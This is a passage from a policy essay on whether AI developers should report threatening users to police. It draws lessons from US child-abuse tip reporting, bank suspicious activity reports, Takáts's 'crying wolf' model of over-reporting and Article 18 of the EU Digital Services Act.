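The lower standard makes sense for finding out who wrote a threat, because police often cannot tell whether a threat is serious until they know whether the user owns a gun or lives near the target. But when police already have the conversation, a name can link an anonymous confession about an illness or an affair to an identifiable person. A judge considering such an order should therefore know what else the developer has already told the police.

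The strongest civil-liberties objection to voluntary reporting is that no independent person has the chance to refuse the disclosure, as someone does with even a weak court order. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* warns that rules focused on reporting would raise privacy and constitutional concerns in Canada. It favours requiring companies to assess risks, publish their safety plans and answer to an independent regulator.

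Faster access also weakens the argument for volunteering whole conversations. But someone still has to give the first warning, because police cannot ask for a chat they don't know about.

### Do police reports deter people from seeking help?

CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* warns that people who use chatbots to explore difficult emotions would change what they say if they thought any remark could lead to a police report. Someone with violent thoughts might then lose a chance to calm down or find professional help.

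OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. When it disclosed that it might report users who threatened others, it also said that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy (TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*). But many people who threaten others are also in distress, and they may not know which rule applies to them. The disclosure angered many users, according to Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, but this doesn't show that they stopped telling ChatGPT about their problems.

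The best evidence of deterrence comes from other settings. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so the fall suggests that surveillance deterred some innocent people. But they were reacting to news of mass government surveillance, and might worry less about a company that reports a few hundred users.

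*Doing Their Duty*, a study of therapists by the economist Griffin Edwards (2014), is closer to the problem of seeking help. It compared US states that adopted different rules after the Tarasoff decision on therapists' duty to warn potential victims. A mandatory duty was associated with a 5% increase in homicides. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, but the study could not observe either directly. Other differences between the states may also explain some of the increase. The result is still a good reason not to assume that more reporting always reduces violence.

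AI developers could measure better than anyone else whether reports to police deter users from discussing sensitive subjects. News of the Florida arrest spread widely on 5 October 2026, so Anthropic could compare how often users discussed anger, abuse or frightening thoughts in the weeks before and after, using ordinary topics such as cooking as a control. This would require only total counts, not users' identities. A fall in conversations with people afraid of a violent partner would be much clearer evidence that the reports were deterring people who needed help than a fall in conversations about hurting people, since some of the users who stopped having those might have been dangerous.

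## Reporting duties for child abuse material and suspicious payments

US law has long required online companies to report child sexual abuse and banks to report suspicious payments. Companies now send millions of reports a year under each duty. The law does not require AI developers to report violent threats, but the experience of these companies offers some evidence of what might happen if governments required developers to report suspected malicious users.

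### What online companies must report

A US company that becomes aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, has run the CyberTipline since 1998. NCMEC tries to work out where the user is and sends the report to the police there.

The law does not require companies to look for the material, which makes it harder for a defendant to argue that a company searched on the government's behalf. Many companies still use hash matching to find copies of known images. NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash, or digital fingerprint, to the list they share. By the end of 2025, 78 companies had chosen to use that list, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

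The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and five companies sent more than three quarters of them. About 77% of all reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports, or about one in 400, because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger.

The number of reports depends heavily on what the law requires. In 2024, Congress extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, and raised the maximum fines for knowingly failing to report. Trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of that year to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*. Trafficking is very unlikely to have become ten times as common. NCMEC thinks, plausibly, that the new figures are closer to the truth, but the higher fines may also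 have led companies to report weaker suspicions. The totals do not show how much of the rise comes from fuller reporting and how much from weaker suspicions.

### How many reports the police can use

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act on, and "informational" if it doesn't or if the image is a viral one that many people have already reported. For 2025 it counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to about two million more than the total number of reports, and NCMEC does not explain why. Between 81% and 88% of reports were referrals, depending on which total is right. It is not known how many of these the police investigated.

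AI companies have sent some of the least useful reports. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. More than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected suspected abuse images in data for training models. None of Amazon's reports contained information that could help the police find an offender or a victim. NCMEC's *The work never stops* (2026) also counted over 133,000 AI-related reports that had too little detail to show how anyone had used AI.

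NCMEC published a list of 12 companies whose reports mostly failed to show where the offence took place. Four were AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. In April 2026, Senator Charles Grassley wrote to tech companies that he was "alarmed" by the quality of reporting (The Washington Times (2026)). By then, Amazon and xAI had begun to send better reports, so at least some of the problem was easy to fix.

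OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 300 times as many per month as its referrals to the police over violence that summer. The comparison exaggerates the difference in the number of people reported, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image. Still, it gives some idea of how much a legal duty and automated detection can increase reporting.

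The Stanford Internet Observatory examined the whole system in 2024 and interviewed 66 people, including police officers and staff at NCMEC and online platforms (Newser's *AI generated child sex abuse may swamp tip line*). It concluded that the CyberTipline is "enormously valuable" and leads to the rescue of children, but that police cannot accurately judge which reports to investigate first (Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*). Two reports of a single uploaded image may look identical even when one user is abusing a child and the other has forwarded a tasteless meme. The researchers suggested that platforms label widely shared memes so that officers could set them aside. This would take little effort and help more than just reducing the number of reports.

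### The father whom Google reported

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill wrote in the New York Times that Google had reported a San Francisco father to NCMEC over medical photographs of his toddler. The child's genitals were swollen, and a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment with a doctor. The father's phone automatically copied them to Google's servers, and Google closed his account two days later.

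Hash matching could not have flagged these pictures because they were new. Google used a classifier that looks for previously unseen abuse images, and its process included human review before a report. A reviewer who saw only the pictures would not have known about the doctor.

The San Francisco police obtained warrants for the father's Google data, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not reach the father because Google had shut down his email and phone service. Google refused to restore the account even after the father sent it the police report.

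The police corrected their part of the mistake, but Google did not. A developer that bans and reports a user at the same time should therefore reconsider the ban if the police clear the user. It can only do that if the police tell it what they found.

### Suspicious activity reports

US banks have filed suspicious activity reports since 1996. A bank must file one when it suspects, or has reason to suspect, that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves illegal activity, or when it can find no reasonable explanation for a transaction that is unusual for the customer. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, whose database hundreds of agencies can search. The bank must not tell the customer about the report.

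Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 financial year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN. (They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions over $10,000, which are required whether or not the transaction seems suspicious.) The most common label on the suspicious activity reports was "other suspicious activity", which appeared on 3.2 million of them.

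FinCEN gives no figure for the share of suspicious activity reports that anyone follows up. The clearest evidence comes from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Of the investigations they opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a filing from a bank or other business, usually a suspicious activity report. But in 88.6% of all the investigations opened that year, the main suspect was already the subject of at least one filing. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" filings, which may mean only that an agent looked them up during an existing case.

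Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the reports started only about 275 IRS investigations (Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*). He presents this as the total for every kind of filing, but FinCEN's percentages indicate that it covers only investigations that began with suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 17,000 of those reports. The true rate must be higher, because the estimate leaves out investigations by the FBI and every other agency.

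Anthony argues that if reports of suspicious payments are mainly useful once the police already suspect someone, the police should get a warrant for the records instead. This is a good argument against collecting millions of reports in advance, though a warrant only helps if the police know which bank to ask. It also gives AI developers another reason to preserve a suspicious account's data and wait for a legal order, except when nobody else is likely to notice the danger.

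Even the agencies know little about which reports help them. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office found that the agencies largely do not record how they use the reports, so FinCEN cannot tell banks much about which ones are useful (ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022)).

### Takáts's model of "crying wolf"

A reporting duty can leave the authorities knowing less, as the economist Előd Takáts shows in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). Large fines can push an honest bank to act like the boy in the fable, who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when the wolf did.

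The model has one bank, one government and one transaction, which has a small prior probability α of being money laundering. It runs as follows:

1. The bank decides whether to pay a cost m to check the transaction. If it does, it sees a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is right with probability δ.
2. The bank decides whether to report, which costs c.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
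4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, the bank pays a fine F. It pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

Consider a bank that has checked a transaction and seen a low signal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of laundering is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

Let I₀ be the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank has not reported. The bank will report even this harmless-looking transaction if the fine it expects is larger than the cost of a report, which means

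F > c / (β₀ × I₀)

Suppose, for example, that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 8.3% for a transaction with a high signal and 0.11% for one with a low signal. Suppose also that a check costs $7.20, a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering. The bank reports only the transactions with a high signal if the fine is between $200,000 and about $8.9 million, and reports every transaction if the fine is higher.

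| Fine | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transaction is laundering | Share of laundering the government uncovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Checks and reports nothing | No reports | 9% |
| $200,000 to $8.9 million | Reports high signals | 8.3% | 67% |
| Above $8.9 million | Reports everything | 1% | 9% |

The last column assumes that the government investigates as hard as the model predicts, which is harder when reports are informative. If the bank reports everything, investigators learn nothing from a report beyond what they already knew, that 1% of transactions are laundering. They do no better than with no reports, and the bank has spent money writing them. As fines rose, a real bank would report progressively weaker suspicions rather than jump from one extreme to the other, so the average report would gradually become less informative.

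Takáts found some support for the model in US data. Fines and reports both rose steeply from the late 1990s, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, and national totals cannot rule those out.

Evidence from Italy is less discouraging. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks reported more, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the model, in which pressure also helps until the fine passes the upper limit. Neither the study nor the model shows where that limit is for any real bank, let alone for an AI developer.

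One of the model's stranger results is that banks should face lower fines for failing to report more harmful crimes. The government investigates those crimes more intensively, so a bank that doesn't report them is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to make it report.

This matters a great deal for violence. Laundering that a bank misses usually stays hidden, but a mass shooting is widely reported, and the police will probably look at the killer's chatbot account. Suppose a careful report costs a developer $1,000, and the developer would certainly pay $10 million if a user it had not reported went on to kill someone. It would save money by reporting anyone with more than a 0.01% chance of killing someone. The penalty would have to be only $20,000 for the developer to use the 5% threshold from the Tumbler Ridge example. Damages from lawsuits have the same effect as fines,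 so if the families suing OpenAI win large awards for failure to warn, AI companies may start to over-report even though no law requires them to report.

### Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union has a reporting duty that fits much more closely the situation of an AI developer whose user threatens violence. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must report when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of a person, whether the crime has happened, is under way or is likely to happen. It must promptly tell the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and provide all the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which state that is, it can go to Europol or to the authorities where it is based.

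The duty has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to all hosting services since February 2024. It may not apply to every chatbot, because a court would have to decide whether a company "hosts" a private conversation with its own model. If it does apply, a developer would have to report a suspicion of a likely killing even if the attack was not imminent, so OpenAI's June 2025 threshold of "credible and imminent planning" would probably have been too high. The developer would not have to report distillation, propaganda or most espionage, however sure it was of who was responsible.

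National authorities still have to decide what counts as a threat to safety. Germany's federal police, the BKA, let companies choose from five categories: terrorism, hate crime, sexual offences against minors, human trafficking and violence (BKA's *FAQs*). The *FAQs* list hate speech under hate crime, although much hate speech threatens nobody's life. They note that suicide is not a crime in Germany, so companies may report a suicidal user but have no duty to.

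The BKA asks for a description of the facts, the time of publication, the account details, a network address if the company has one, and a reference number for questions. If the company has already reported the same material to NCMEC, it only needs to send that report's number. Both rules would have prevented some of the waste in the American system.

There is little public evidence on how well Article 18 works. The European Commission consulted companies and authorities from November 2025 to January 2026, partly to find out which aspects of the duty needed clarifying and which crimes each country thought it covered (European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026)). The Commission was still asking these questions two years after the duty began to apply to every hosting service, which suggests that companies have been interpreting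 the trigger differently. Without a count of notices and their results, outsiders cannot tell whether the narrower trigger has prevented over-reporting.

### How far the comparison holds

Reporting of child abuse material works as well as it does largely because companies can check images against a list of known ones. AI developers have nothing similar for most of the users they suspect.

| Suspicion | What the company can check it against | What remains uncertain |
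|---|---|---|
| Known abuse image | A list of images that analysts have reviewed | Why the user had it |
| New abuse image | No list, only a classifier's estimate and a reviewer's opinion | Whether it shows abuse, and why the user had it |
| Suspicious payment | The customer's verified identity and past payments | What the money is for |
| Violent plan in a chat | The user's other conversations | Whether the user means it |
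| State sponsor | Servers and methods from earlier cases | Who ordered the work |

Companies are already less accurate at detecting new abuse images than known ones. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for new images. One company that tested it confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags, and at another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). The classifier correctly flagged only about 61% of abuse images that OpenAI's test data labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for other groups (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, 2026). Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with publishing these figures, since other makers of such classifiers have not. No AI developer has published comparable figures for detecting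 violent intent, where people can disagree even more about which answers are correct.

Reports about violent or state-linked users are therefore more like suspicious activity reports than like matches to known images. They are worse than banks' reports in one respect, because a bank has to verify who its customers are, while an AI developer may have only an email address and the details of a stolen credit card.

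Governments also agree more about child abuse than about political violence. NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories, and sending a report abroad usually makes sense because nearly every country treats child abuse as a serious crime. A similar clearing house for "extremists" or "threats to public order" might send a dissident's conversations to the security service the dissident was criticising. If governments copied NCMEC's model for threats of violence, staff would have to decide case by case whether to trust a foreign police force with the report.

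### Ways to limit over-reporting

A narrow trigger is the simplest protection. A legal duty for AI developers could cover suspected plans to kill or seriously injure people, as Article 18 roughly does and the guidelines under Canada's Bill C-34 would. It should not cover judgments that a foreign state is behind an activity, because a developer that faced a fine for missing a spy would have reason to report ordinary users from China or Iran. The duty should apply only to what a developer's staff have read and judged to be a threat. If an automated flag counted as awareness, the developer would have to report everything its software flagged.

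The law should also keep officials from informally widening what triggers a report. Members of Congress allege that FinCEN and the FBI sent banks broad search criteria and encouraged them to file suspicious activity reports on customers who matched, according to *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans bank accounts* by Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group. The lawmakers want an official investigation to establish the facts. If the allegation is right, the agencies used the reporting system to search through bank customers whom nobody suspected.

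Rules about what a report must contain would help too. Takáts suggested charging banks a fee for each report, because every weak report makes the others less useful. Requiring a developer to explain its suspicion, include the model's replies and state its confidence would have a similar effect, because the work takes staff time. In the example above, doubling the cost of a report to $200 would double the fine at which the bank starts to report everything, to nearly $18 million. The extra work also gives the police useful information, which a fee would not.

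Developers could also state how confident they are in each suspicion they report, so that the police could read the strongest reports first. In Takáts's model, the bank can only report or stay silent, so the police cannot tell a weak suspicion from a strong one. Developers would state their confidence honestly only if the law never punished them for giving low confidence to a case that turned out to be real. Stating confidence would not protect the privacy of innocent users, because their conversations would still reach the police.

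Giving developers feedback would take fewer resources. If the police told a developer the result of each report, the developer could adjust its thresholds and lift mistaken bans. NCMEC already notifies companies whose reports consistently lack substance. In March 2025, almost three decades after banks began filing suspicious activity reports, the IRS's criminal investigators announced a partnership with banks called Feedback in Response to Strategic Threats (CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*). A reporting duty for AI developers should include feedback from the first day, with a deadline for the police to reply.

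Penalties for bad reports need more care, because a developer that could be fined for every mistake would stop reporting doubtful but serious cases. The law should punish carelessness instead. A developer might pay a fine if it sent the police a conversation that no employee had read, left out replies suggesting that a threat was fiction, or kept sending reports without the details needed to locate anyone. A developer that read the whole conversation and stated its doubts should not be fined if it turned out to be wrong.
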